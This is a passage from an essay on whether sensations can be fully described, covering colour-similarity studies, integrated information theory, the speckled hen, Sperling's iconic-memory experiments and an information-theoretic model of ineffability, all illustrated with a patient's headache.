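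Kawakita and colleagues say that they did not match one individual with another. They estimate that this would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, which they plan to collect. According to a University of Tokyo press release (2025), it is impossible at present to tell whether people see colours the same way.

Matching two individuals wouldn't rule out an inverted spectrum either. If colour space were symmetrical between red and green, a man who had the two exchanged would give the same ratings as everybody else, so the program would pair his experience of tomatoes with theirs. Kawakita and colleagues accept that a match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They add that language models can produce a colour structure that matches the human one, but they don't conclude that the models see colours. Allen uses the same example to argue against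 inferring shared colours from shared structure.

Kawakita and colleagues also suggest that if two people's structures don't match, their experiences must differ. This seems safer, but it doesn't identify which experiences differ. Allen points out that if each colour is defined by its relations to all the others, a person who sees red differently must see every other colour differently too. On that view, a man who confuses red with green would also have an unusual experience of blue, even if he never made a mistake about blue things. A structuralist could soften this by saying that his experience of blue differs only slightly, since most of its relations are the same.

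Ratings may also reflect things other than how colours look. Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat, who saw no colours, evidently relied on knowledge to rank colour names. Kawakita and colleagues showed people actual colours, but acknowledge that concepts could still have affected the ratings.

Young children are still learning colour words, so their judgements help test whether the structure of adults' colour similarity judgements comes from vocabulary. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports a rating task given to Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), they compared nine colours on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and the youngest could answer on a touch panel. About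 half of the three-year-olds tested finished the task and gave reliable answers. The structures were much alike at all ages and in both countries, with small changes in some pairs as children grew older. This makes it unlikely that the adults' structure comes mainly from their vocabulary, although the three-year-olds who couldn't do the task might have judged the colours differently.

Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything*, think that even the small changes with age come from errors in the children's answers. They simulated children by adding errors to the adults' ratings. They replaced 20 per cent of the answers with random ones for three-year-olds and 5 per cent for twelve-year-olds, and varied the rest more for younger children. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones. If adults rate a pair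 near one end of a four-point scale, errors can only move the average towards the middle, so careless answers look like a different opinion about the colours. This leaves the main result of Moriguchi and colleagues intact, and if anything suggests that the children are more like the adults than their ratings showed.

Bosten and Franklin's other criticism is more damaging. They argue that similarity ratings can't isolate anything specific to qualia, because models of simple colour signals early in the visual system can account well for the ratings. Two people might agree that red is closer to orange than to blue because their eyes respond similarly, whatever happens later in their brains. Measuring the brain directly doesn't remove the difficulty. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity while 15 people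 looked at reds, greens and yellows, and used the patterns to predict which colour a person was seeing. Bartels said the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

The method would be harder to apply to headaches than to colours. A researcher can show someone two colours side by side, but the woman would have to rate most pairs of headaches from memory.

### Structure inside a single experience

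Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, describes an experience by the structure within it instead of the structure between experiences. Hendren and colleagues, who include Tononi, state its central claim as "all quality is structure". If they are right, Schlick's contrast between structure and content disappears, because the content of the woman's headache is itself a structure that somebody could in principle write down.

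Integrated information theory starts from properties that its supporters think every experience must have, such as being unified and having parts. They turn these into requirements on whatever physical system produces the experience. An algorithm takes a set of units, such as neurons, along with their current state and the probability of each state leading to another. It finds which groups of units have causes and effects within the system that their members would not have separately, and how those causes and effects overlap. The groups and overlaps make up a "Φ-structure". According to the theory, the structure's shape accounts for what the experience is like, and its total integrated information, Φ, accounts for how much experience there is.

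Supporters have had most success with experiences whose parts people can notice. For example, visual space seems to consist of regions that lie inside one another or overlap, and supporters look for a matching pattern of causes in the brain. They have much less to say about red or pain. Hendren and colleagues admit that red "just feels monolithically red" and that its supposed inner structure, which they call a colour kernel, is a placeholder for now. Dennett's guitar string example gives some support to the idea of hidden parts, but nobody has yet learned to notice any in red.

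In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to IIT by showing that a large, regular arrangement of simple logic gates could have far more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. He took this as a refutation, but Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that for any network with feedback there is one without feedback that responds to every input in the same way. According to IIT, the network without feedback has no experience. Both networks would rate red as closer to orange than to blue, so their ratings could not show that either had the Φ-structure of someone seeing colours. Worries about testing also contributed to a 2023 open letter in which more than a hundred researchers called the theory pseudoscience.

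Kleiner's criticism is most relevant to whether a structure could describe a headache. IIT's algorithm produces a mathematical object but doesn't specify how its parts correspond to the parts of an experience. Chalmers calls this the theory's Rosetta Stone problem. People can point to what they mean by "similar colours", but for an animal or a machine we may have only the mathematics. Kleiner argues that if the claim is only that the experience has *some* relations with this structure, Newman's objection applies, and the claim is empty except for what it implies about the number of elements.

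Hendren and colleagues reply that the relations between colours aren't arbitrary, because each colour has an inner structure that explains them. Red, for example, is closer to orange than to blue because of the inner structures of the three colours. This would explain the relations, but Newman's objection also applies to the inner structure, which itself consists of elements and relations. A better answer for IIT is that its relations are causal, unlike those among the spoons. This restricts which systems have the structure, but it doesn't explain why that structure should feel like red and not like a smell. On that point, IIT offers only the assertion that the structure and the experience are identical.

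In the title of their chapter, Hendren and colleagues ask whether similarity judgments, which compare experiences from outside, could reveal the structure inside one. They suggest that the judgments could at least guide the search for it. Researchers would identify the neurons responsible for colour and calculate the Φ-structure that each colour produces. They would then look for a pattern in those structures that makes red's more similar to orange's than to blue's, to the same degree as in people's ratings. Such a pattern would be a candidate for what makes an experience one of colour. Hendren and colleagues expect the approach to be even more useful for tastes and smells, where it isn't obvious whether, say, a dry red wine will seem closer to a sweet red or to a dry white.

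Nobody can yet calculate full Φ-structures from brain recordings, and the current version of IIT has no agreed way to measure how similar two of them are. Hendren and colleagues propose using Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport for this.

Even with better computers, the distances between experiences would put only weak limits on what is inside them. Many different inner structures could give the same similarities, just as cities with very different streets could be the same distances apart. And if researchers search a complicated mathematical object for whatever pattern fits the ratings, finding one is poor evidence for the theory. A stricter test would be to find the pattern using people with typical colour vision, then use it to predict from colour-blind people's neurons which colours they will rate as alike.

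## Whether a sensation has more detail than its owner can report

A description is complete if it leaves out nothing that is there. The throb of the woman's headache may be slightly indefinite, without the exact feel she assumes it has. If so, her description, "dull, somewhere behind the left eye", may leave out less than she thinks.

### The speckled hen

Gilbert Ryle put a puzzle about indefinite experiences to A. J. Ayer. Someone glances once, in good light, at a hen with, say, 47 speckles on its near side, and she can tell that it has many speckles but not how many. Ayer held that she directly sees a speckled appearance, and Ryle asked how many speckles that appearance has. If it has 47, it has a feature that does not appear to her, which is odd because an appearance is supposed to be exactly as it seems. If it has many speckles but no particular number, it is indefinite in a way that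 most philosophers think nothing real can be. Roderick Chisholm thought the real problem concerned knowledge. In a 1942 paper quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024), he wrote that we are "unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice".

Tye holds that someone looking at a speckled hen sees all the speckles without seeing each one. Fred Dretske thought that she could see each one and still be unaware of how many there are, because the number is a fact about the speckles and she hasn't counted them. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, thinks that each of them is right about some cases, and illustrates this with a flock of geese. From very far away, the flock looks like a dark cloud. A little closer, it looks like a mass of dots, too small and too many for the viewer to follow any one of them, as in Tye's account. Closer still, she can pick out any goose and keep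 her eyes on it, as in Dretske's account. If there are only five geese and they are very near, she sees how many there are.

The two middle cases need different descriptions. When the viewer can follow any goose, a full description of her experience has to mention every goose, but when she sees only a mass of dots, a drawing that showed each goose in its place would include more than she saw. Munton's *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* traces the puzzle to the assumption that people see general features, such as being speckled, only by seeing more specific ones. People often see the general feature first and sometimes never see the specific ones.

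The woman's headache probably contains both sorts of case. If the doctor asks how many times it throbbed in the last minute, she may have felt every throb without counting, and she can count during the next minute. If the doctor asks her to draw the edge of the painful area, she may hesitate over a couple of centimetres, because the pain probably doesn't feel as if it stops at an exact line. A map with a sharp border would then be wrong, however carefully she drew it. The same may be true of the rate. An artery may pulse at a rate that no finite decimal gives exactly, but the throb might feel only a little faster than one a second, in which case those words could be as exact as the feeling. These examples remove one reason for thinking that sensations must have unlimited detail, namely that their causes do, but they don't prove that the detail is limited.

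### Matches that do not add up

One might try to measure how much detail there is by counting the sensations a person can tell apart. Psychologists measure a just-noticeable difference by presenting two stimuli many times and asking which is stronger. They take the smallest difference that the person judges correctly on an agreed share of trials, often 75 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Counting sensations this way assumes that each such step is one new sensation, which may not be true.

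Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, describe a difficulty that can arise with paint chips. The first chip looks the same as the second, and the second looks the same as the third, but the first and third look different. Similarly, suppose that a person notices a difference in warmth on the skin only if it is at least 1 unit, and that three warmths, A, B and C, measure 0, 0.6 and 1.2. A matches B and B matches C, since each pair is 0.6 apart, but A and C are 1.2 apart and feel different. If matching meant feeling exactly the same, A would have to feel exactly like C. So either two of these sensations differ without the person noticing, or B feels one way beside A and another way beside C.

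Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton were among the first to resist the idea that matching can fail in this way, and Raffman and others have since stressed that how a thing looks depends on what is near it. Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that if A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, then A always looks the same as C. She wants to protect the truism that if two things look the same in colour and one looks red, so does the other. If thirty patches ran from red to yellow and each looked the same as the next, the truism would imply that the second patch looks red because the first does, and so on to the thirtieth, which is plainly yellow. Fara concludes that two neighbouring patches somewhere in the row must look different.

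Chuard and Corry reply that this does not affect shorter runs. Patches 5, 6 and 7 may all look red even if 5 and 7 differ, and the truism about red still holds. The reply works for a broad word like "red", but less well for another of Fara's truisms, that things which match in appearance must share the same look. That truism concerns exact looks, which are what someone counting sensations wants to count. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* (2012) argues that a modified form of the problem remains even after allowing for the effect of surroundings. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong and Michael Dummett, had earlier concluded from the problem that there are no appearances to count.

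Different ways of counting a person's sensations of warmth give different totals. Consider a person who can tell two levels apart only if they differ by at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If she starts at 0 and moves up each time to the first level she can tell from the last, she will find 11 levels. But 0.6 matches both 0 and 1, meaning she can't tell it from either. Nelson Goodman proposed that two qualities are the same only if they match exactly the same things. By that test 0 and 0.6 are different, because 1.2 matches 0.6 but not 0. But the test separates any two levels, however close. For example, it separates 0 and 0.01, because 1.005 matches 0.01 but not 0. The test therefore gives infinitely many levels, even though the person's skin and judgement haven't changed.

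Real thresholds are also blurred. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time about a difference of 1 unit may be right 53 per cent of the time about a tenth of a unit, and an experimenter could establish that over thousands of trials. The same stimulus may also feel different each time, because the nerves that carry the signal are noisy. Counts of noticeable steps, which researchers have made for pain and colour, measure how finely a person sorts stimuli under one procedure, not how many sensations the person can have.

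### Sperling's letters

Some detail may also go unreported because a person forgets it before she can mention it, even though she could easily notice it. For decades, people who had glimpsed a card of letters told psychologists that they had seen more than they could remember. Asking them what else they had seen didn't help, because by then they had forgotten it. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, avoided this problem by testing them as teachers test students, with questions on a part of the material they couldn't predict.

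Five participants, four students and one faculty member, looked at cards lit for a twentieth of a second. The hardest cards had twelve symbols in three rows of four, with two consonants and two digits in each row. In "whole report", participants wrote down everything they could, guessing where necessary, and a symbol counted only if it was in the right place. They averaged 4.3 out of 12. They got about as many right on cards of six or eight letters, and varying the exposure of a six-letter card from 15 milliseconds to half a second made no consistent difference.

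In "partial report", a tone sounded as soon as the card went dark. Participants had to report the top row after a high tone, the middle row after a middle tone and the bottom row after a low tone. The tones came in random order, so participants could not know in advance which row to report. They got about three of the four symbols right, whichever row it was. Sperling multiplied this score by three, the number of rows, and estimated that 9.1 of the 12 symbols were still available to them when the tone sounded. Individual figures ranged from 8.1 to 11.0.

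He then varied the timing of the tone. When it came a twentieth of a second before the flash, participants got 82 per cent of the row right, which corresponds to 9.8 symbols on the card. When it came a full second after the flash, they got 38 per cent, or about 4.6 symbols, hardly more than in whole report. In one participant, most of the advantage over whole report had gone within a quarter of a second. When the delay was long, participants were also tempted to guess which tone was coming and concentrate on one row, so Sperling changed his instructions to discourage this.

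### Did anyone experience twelve letters?

Sperling had shown that information about most of the symbols survived the flash. The philosopher Ned Block thinks that the participants also experienced most of them. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, he notes that they could report three or four letters from any row, and that they said they saw all or almost all of the array. If they were right, the surviving information was conscious. But the memory that people use for thinking and reporting holds only about four items, so experience must have a larger capacity than the system that reports it. Block calls this "overflow". He puts the number of letters experienced at about 10.5, which is higher than Sperling's average of 9.1, but either number would support his argument equally well.

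Overflow is compatible with every detail of the experience being reportable. A participant could have reported any letter on the card if the tone had cued it. Block compares this to a lottery in which most people must lose, although any ticket could win.

Michael Cohen and Dennett reject the inference from information to experience. In a passage that Block quotes, they say that the letters' identities are "stored unconsciously until the cue brings them to the focus of attention". On this view, a participant experiences rows of letters before the cue, but no letter in particular. Block finds it hard to understand what such an experience would be like, and he says there is no independent evidence of an unconscious visual memory with so much detail. The example of the speckled hen weakens his first objection. If a person can see many speckles without seeing a definite number of them, she can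 perhaps see letters without seeing which letters they are. His second objection is stronger, because Cohen and Dennett's account requires the detail to be stored somewhere before the cue.

Sid Kouider and his colleagues tried to show that participants saw less than they believed. They put a few reversed or rotated letters in the array, and participants sometimes reported a normal R when the row they had not been asked about contained a reversed one. Block answers that these errors were rare, at 10 to 15 per cent, and that the display was faint and followed by a pattern that interfered with it. Participants in this experiment had only about 4.4 of 12 letters available, so there was little detail beyond what they could report to study.

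In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Phillips raises an objection to Block that doesn't require any detailed unconscious picture of the kind Block doubts. Block can add up the three rows only if a participant who heard the high tone would have had the same experience of the card had she heard the low one. This may be false even though the card has gone when the tone sounds, because later events can change how people experience earlier ones. In a 1986 experiment by Weisstein and Wong, viewers saw a tilted line for a twentieth of a second and then the picture that looks like either a vase or two faces. When they saw the part of the picture where the line had been as background, it interfered most with their perception of the line if it appeared about six-tenths of a second later. Sounds can also change what two moving dots appear to do. So the high tone may cause a participant to experience the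 top row in detail, and the low tone the bottom row. Sperling's 9.1 letters would then combine parts of three different experiences that nobody had all at once. Phillips doesn't prove that this happens, but he shows that Block's sum depends on its not happening and that the delays are short enough for it to be possible.

Experiments in Amsterdam used delays too long for this explanation. Participants saw eight rectangles, then saw eight again after a pause and had to say whether a particular one had turned. If a cue identified that rectangle one second after the first display vanished, they had about seven of the eight available. If the cue came after four seconds, they still had five, and if it came only with the second display, they had four. Phillips accepts that his point about tones doesn't apply here, but says that people could detect the change using information they were never conscious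 of. Block cites another version with coloured objects, in which people had to detect the change and also pick the original object from four pictures. They could do this for about four objects with an early cue and little more than one with a late cue. Block admits that they could in principle have chosen unconsciously, but thinks this is less plausible.

Such replies are always possible because of what Block himself has called the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Researchers need to know whether being able to report something is part of being conscious of it before they can find out whether people are conscious of what they can't report. But their evidence about consciousness comes from reports.

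### Newer evidence

Dennett later defended a position between the two. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, hold that people see more than a handful of objects but "far less than we think we do". On their view, people experience a scene partly as a summary, such as the average size of a group of circles. *An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that circles of different sizes, experienced only through their average, would all have to look the same size. A defender could answer that none of them looks any exact size, just as none of Tye's speckles stands out individually. However, Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that when people report such summaries explicitly, they understate how much they have taken in about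 the group.

Block's argument relies on what participants say about their experience, and researchers in newer studies have asked about it more carefully. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, when researchers repeated Sperling's task and let observers choose answers that described partial awareness, the observers said their experience of the letters was partial and generic. Earlier participants who said they "saw them all" may have meant only that they saw that the card was full of letters.

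Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, tested how well people knew what they had seen. They showed 101 participants a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then waited either a quarter of a second or eight seconds before asking where one letter had been and how confident the participant was. The computer added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, so everyone was right about half the time. At the short delay, participants managed more letters, as Sperling would have expected, but their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Comay and colleagues conclude that the extra information is less accessible to consciousness than the information people retain for longer.

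Their result counts against the view that all the letters are clearly available for inspection. It is weaker evidence about how the ring looked at the time. Over eight seconds a person can rehearse the letters she remembers, and she then knows at once whether the letter in question is among them. That alone could improve her confidence judgements, even if the whole ring had looked sharp.

Other recent work supports Phillips's suspicion about cues. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*, participants glimpsed a written word before a second image covered it, and then heard a spoken word. If the spoken word was related in meaning, they more often detected and identified the written one, and said they had seen it more clearly. They were no better at saying whether it was in capitals or where on the screen it had been. So a later event can apparently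 bring the meaning of a word into consciousness without its visual detail. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* found that even a tone that only alerted people after the stimulus could change how often they said they had seen it. The experiment could not show whether the tone made an unconscious trace conscious or gave access to an experience people were already having.

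People may also fail to report things they did take in. In studies of inattentional blindness, participants busy with a task miss something that appears unexpectedly. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that participants who denied noticing the object could still do better than chance at reporting its location, colour and shape. Some of them may have seen it faintly and been reluctant to say yes, in which case their "no" understated what they experienced.

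### Examining a headache

The woman's headache lasts for hours, whereas Sperling's participants had only a fraction of a second, so a limit of four items at a time need not limit her final report. She can attend to the place, then the rhythm, then the way each throb fades, and dictate what she finds as she goes. Even if Block is right that her headache contains far more at any moment than she can report just then, she could report each detail in answer to some question. But the headache has to stay the same while she works through the questions, and headaches don't reliably do that.

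Her attention can change the headache. In *Attention Modulates Spinal Cord Responses to Pain* (2012), Christian Sprenger and colleagues applied painful heat to volunteers' arms during a memory task. When the task was harder, the heat hurt less and the spinal cord responded less to it, so the distraction changed more than what the volunteers said. The woman's headache may therefore hurt more when she studies it for the doctor than it did while she was working. She may describe accurately how it feels now but have no way to inspect how it felt then. The doctor's questions might also act like Sperling's tones. If she is asked whether the throb is sharper towards the temple, she may begin to feel it as sharper there.

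It is also unclear whether the headache hurt during the hour when an absorbing film made her forget it. Yoni Amir and colleagues tested a similar case with sound, in a study described by Eisenkoeck (2023), in *Cognitive psychology*. They played a mixture of sounds that sometimes included a steady hiss called pink noise, and faded out everything else. They reasoned that someone who denied hearing the hiss but noticed a change when it stopped must have been experiencing it without knowing. Although that is a natural way to describe the experience, which many people have had with a refrigerator, the brain could register the hiss unconsciously and alert the person only to its end. Cohen and Dennett can therefore still explain the result.

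Schwitzgebel doubts that people are good at this kind of self-examination even when conditions are favourable. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) he argues that they make large mistakes about their current experiences. For example, many believe that they see a wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead and bring a playing card slowly in from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can tell its suit. But *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* mentions a study in which people who judged their vision during a task did know that it was less sharp towards the edges. Perhaps people are wrong mainly when they generalise.

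The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments in the day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and he interviews them about it within a day. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel question one woman about a series of these moments and argue over how far to believe her. Hurlburt thinks that with practice and careful questions people can describe single moments well, but that they are often wrong about what their experience is usually like. Schwitzgebel remains more sceptical about the details, which an interviewer's questions and a person's own theories can easily influence.

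With a beeper, the woman could report her headache more reliably in some ways than she could in a consultation. The beep would catch the pain before she had deliberately turned her attention to it, and "at ten past three it was pulsing" is less likely to be wrong than "my headaches are dull". But she would be describing a moment that had just passed, and if pain leaves a trace as brief as Sperling's letters did, the finest detail would be gone before she could write it down.

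A fluent description of a headache doesn't establish how much detail the person felt. Some researchers, in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, hoped that free speech or drawings would reveal richness that simple yes-or-no tests miss. Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, tested a measure of this kind, which scores how specifically people's words fit a picture shown for 67 milliseconds. Participants gave up to five words for each picture. If the score measured the richness of experience, it should have fallen when the pictures were blurred or had no colour, but it didn't. Participants also listed things that suited the general scene but weren't in the picture. A woman who has read about migraine might likewise say "pulsing" and "behind the eye" because headaches like hers usually have those features, and a doctor who already expected them would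 find her description convincing.

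## Measuring in bits what a report leaves out

A description can convince a doctor and still leave out most of what the patient felt. Information theory offers a way to measure how much it leaves out. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. An engineer working on this problem can ignore what the messages mean and needs to know only which messages the sender might have selected and how likely each one was.

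Suppose that the woman gets eight kinds of headache, all equally likely. Call the sensation S. Its entropy, H(S), is the average number of bits, or answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions, that a listener needs in order to find out which kind she has:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of headache *s*, and the sum runs over all eight. Each has a probability of 1/8, so H(S) is 3 bits, and a listener can find the right one with three questions that each halve the list. If half her headaches were of one kind and the other seven kinds shared the rest equally, the entropy would be only about 2.4 bits, because the listener could often guess correctly.

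Now suppose that she has just two words, "sharp" and "dull", and that each covers four of the eight headaches. Call her report M. The mutual information, I(S;M), is the average amount by which the report reduces the listener's uncertainty, which in this case is 1 bit. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains:

H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S;M) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits

A listener who hears "dull" still has four headaches to choose from, so 2 bits are missing. If the speaker said nothing, all 3 bits would be missing. If she numbered her eight headaches from 000 to 111, gave the listener the list and reported the three-digit code, no bits would be missing.

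Mistakes also reduce the information in a report. If she picks the wrong word at random one time in ten, her report carries only about half a bit. But if she always swaps "sharp" and "dull", a listener who knows this still gets the full bit, because mutual information measures how reliably her reports correspond to her sensations, whatever words she uses.

### Where the loss might happen

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) defines the richness of an experience as H(S), the entropy of the conscious state S. It defines ineffability as H(S|M), the uncertainty about S that remains once the message M is known. Ineffability in this sense comes in degrees, so a sensation can be partly communicable. The paper attributes much of the loss to the way brain activity settles into stable states.

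The activity of a group of neurons at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. As the activity changes, the point traces a trajectory. In many networks, trajectories that start in different places move towards the same small region, called an attractor, and stay there until something disturbs them. The points that lead to an attractor form its basin, like the slopes that drain into a lake. People see the Necker cube, a line drawing, in one of two orientations and never as a mixture, and each orientation probably corresponds to an attractor. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak trained an artificial network to remember whether the last signal on each of three channels was positive or negative. The network developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination.

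The model has four steps:

1. Activity in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, follows a trajectory X.
2. The experience S depends only on the trajectory and on how the person's brain is wired. Ji and colleagues do not say what the dependence is.
3. The trajectory settles near an attractor A.
4. The parts of the brain that produce speech receive A instead of X, and produce the report M.

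The last step comes from global workspace theory, according to which the brain must amplify information and hold it steady for about a tenth of a second before speech, planning and memory can use it.

Many trajectories end in the same attractor, so knowing the attractor is not enough to work out the trajectory. In symbols, H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), where H(X|A) is greater than zero. The report depends on the experience only through the attractor, so the data processing inequality applies. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) summarises this theorem as saying that processing outcomes cannot increase mutual information. I(S;M) therefore cannot exceed I(S;A), which means the report loses at least as much information about the experience as the attractor does.

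Suppose the woman's eight headaches lead to four attractors, two headaches to each. The attractor then carries 2 of the 3 bits. With a vocabulary of two words she conveys 1 bit, and with four words she conveys 2. Even ten thousand words would convey only 2, because nothing that reaches her speech distinguishes the two headaches in each pair. The limits of vocabulary, which William James complained about, would therefore explain only one of the 2 bits she leaves out when she has two words.

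The example assumes that the paired headaches feel different, which the mathematics does not prove. Ji and colleagues prove that attractors carry less information than trajectories, and that experiences carry no more than trajectories. Both statements would be true if experiences carried exactly as much information as attractors, in which case nothing would be lost until the woman spoke. Block and Dennett disagree on this point, and the model is officially neutral. Ji and colleagues are attracted to counting the passing states on the way to an attractor as conscious, partly because people report that their experience is richer than they can say. But they also suggest that an attractor may include an estimate of the size of its own basin, and so of how much information has been lost. That could explain why the woman feels she knows more about the throb than she can say. It also weakens the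 argument that the passing states are conscious, since people would then report the extra richness whether or not they had experienced it.

Ji and colleagues expect the loss to be large because a trajectory involves billions of neurons, whereas working memory holds a handful of items. They are comparing the attractor with the trajectory, but much of the trajectory's detail may make no difference to experience, so the loss that matters could be far smaller. One experiment they describe suggests that settling can lose little information. Bathellier and colleagues found in 2012 that small populations of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice jumped between one, two or three patterns of response. A computer given only the patterns that had occurred could identify the sound 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when it had the full activity. Settling had removed almost nothing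 that helped to tell those sounds apart, though it may have removed finer differences that nobody tested.

### Reporting the same headache again

The model covers one trajectory, one attractor and one message. Ji and colleagues mention more complex exchanges as something they could have modelled but didn't. A headache that lasts all afternoon gives the woman time for many reports, and this changes the limit. Her reports together can carry as much as all the attractors together:

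I(S; M₁, …, Mₖ) ≤ I(S; A₁, …, Aₖ)

Suppose her eight headaches differ in three respects, each being sharp or dull, throbbing or steady, and narrow or wide. When the doctor asks whether the pain is sharp or dull, her brain settles into one of two states, and she answers. Questions about rhythm and width each lead to a different pair of states. No single answer carries more than 1 bit, but the three answers together identify the headache. If the doctor asked "sharp or dull?" three times and got a reliable answer each time, he would still have only 1 bit.

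If her brain is noisy, even repeating one question can help. Ji and colleagues point out that a state near the border between two basins may fall into either, with a probability that depends on how close to the border it is. She would call a headache far inside the "dull" basin "dull" every time, but might call a borderline one "dull" six times in ten. After a hundred independent answers, the doctor would usually know the true rate to within about five percentage points. He could then estimate how dull the headache was, even though she had only ever said "sharp" or "dull". Psychologists measure just-noticeable differences similarly. But the headache has to stay the same for all hundred questions, and the answers have to be independent, which is difficult because she will remember what she said a minute ago.

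Some differences in feeling might escape any number of reports because they would never affect which attractor her brain reached, or how often, whatever anyone asked her. The model allows for such differences but gives no estimate of how many there are.

### Complexity without probabilities

A listener can use these measures only if he knows which headaches the woman might have and how likely each one is. Her friends and her doctor know neither, so for communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer a measure that does not use probabilities.

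The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed general-purpose language, that prints *x* and stops. A one-line program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print the results of a million coin tosses. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*.

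Grünwald and Vitányi contrast complexity with entropy by imagining a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is as long and complicated as an encyclopedia. They quote Andrei Kolmogorov's view that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not a novel, since it is unclear what set of possible novels to consider. However, according to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), the entropy of a computable probability distribution is roughly the average complexity of the strings it generates.

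Ji and colleagues give a further reason for preferring conditional Kolmogorov complexity to conditional entropy. Suppose Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven when Alice thinks and talks about tennis. The conditional entropy is low, because anyone who knew of this habit could infer Alice's thought from Bob's, yet Bob has not understood her. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high, because a thought about Beethoven is little help in constructing a thought about tennis. They conclude that complexity captures the absolute difference between two experiences.

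That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that one person's colour experiences were the exact negative of another's, so that a record of hers had a 0 wherever a record of his had a 1. "Change every digit" is a very short program, so the conditional complexity would be close to zero. Yet fresh snow would look to her as coal looks to him. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes one state from another, and that program can be short even when the states are very different.

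A string's complexity, the length of its shortest description, is also impossible to calculate in general. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a theorem that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L, above which nobody can use the system to prove a lower bound on any particular string's complexity. On typical machines, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone could prove that a headache has a short description by writing that description down. But if a recording of the headache ran to billions of digits, nobody could prove that it needed more than those few thousand bits, although nearly all strings of that length need more.

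### The cost of a different mind

Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to connect ineffability with the difference between two minds. Let *m* be what the woman says and *s* what she feels. Let p_speaker be the probability distribution over states that her brain gives rise to, and p_listener the corresponding distribution for her listener. Drawing on a theorem by Grünwald and Vitányi, they derive:

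0 ≤ E[K(s | m, p_listener)] − H(S | m) ≤ K(p_speaker | p_listener) + c

E is the average over the sensations that could have led her to say *m*. H(S|m) is the uncertainty that *m* would leave for somebody who knew her distribution. The middle expression is therefore the number of additional bits the listener needs because he starts from his own distribution instead of hers. That number is at most the length of the shortest program that turns his distribution into hers, plus a constant *c* that is the same for every pair of people.

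For example, "dull" leaves four equally likely headaches, so H(S|m) is 2 bits. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to turn the listener's distribution into the woman's, and that *c* is 50. On average, he would then need at least 2 and at most 1,052 further bits to specify her headache completely. If the two distributions were identical, the maximum would be about 52.

Ji and colleagues think this supports the common belief that people who resemble us understand our experiences better. It shows that the number of extra bits must be low if two people are alike, but not that it must be high if they differ, because the right-hand side is only an upper bound. A listener may differ from the woman in language, memories and taste in music, all of which make her distribution harder to derive from his, and still have a very similar range of headaches. The derivation includes a tighter bound that accounts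 for this by replacing her whole distribution with her distribution over the sensations that fit this particular message, so differences unrelated to dull headaches don't affect it.

The same caution applies to a listener who has been blind since birth and hears someone describe red. Ji and colleagues say his brain might differ so much from the speaker's that knowing his own distribution is almost no help. That is possible, but the bound doesn't imply it.

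Listeners can also get better at this. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people with migraine may have learned to turn their words into a fairly accurate picture of what they feel, and a patient who knows how the doctor thinks can choose words accordingly. Ji and colleagues include both kinds of skill in their model. *Now is the time*, a later paper that takes up the model, adds that some of the loss may depend on how well two people can synchronise with each other. None of these measures shows how much a listener will actually recover, because a short program for reconstructing the headache may exist that nobody's brain can find or run.

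### Mary's distribution

Ji and colleagues apply their result to Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. She has memorised how brains respond to red, but her own brain has never responded that way and, as they describe her, cannot. They count this as a difference in how two brains function rather than a gap in her knowledge. In their view, she gains a new way for her brain to behave when she leaves the room. They say this is closest to Lewis's view that she gains an ability, and further from Conee's view that she gains acquaintance or Loar's that she gains a new concept.

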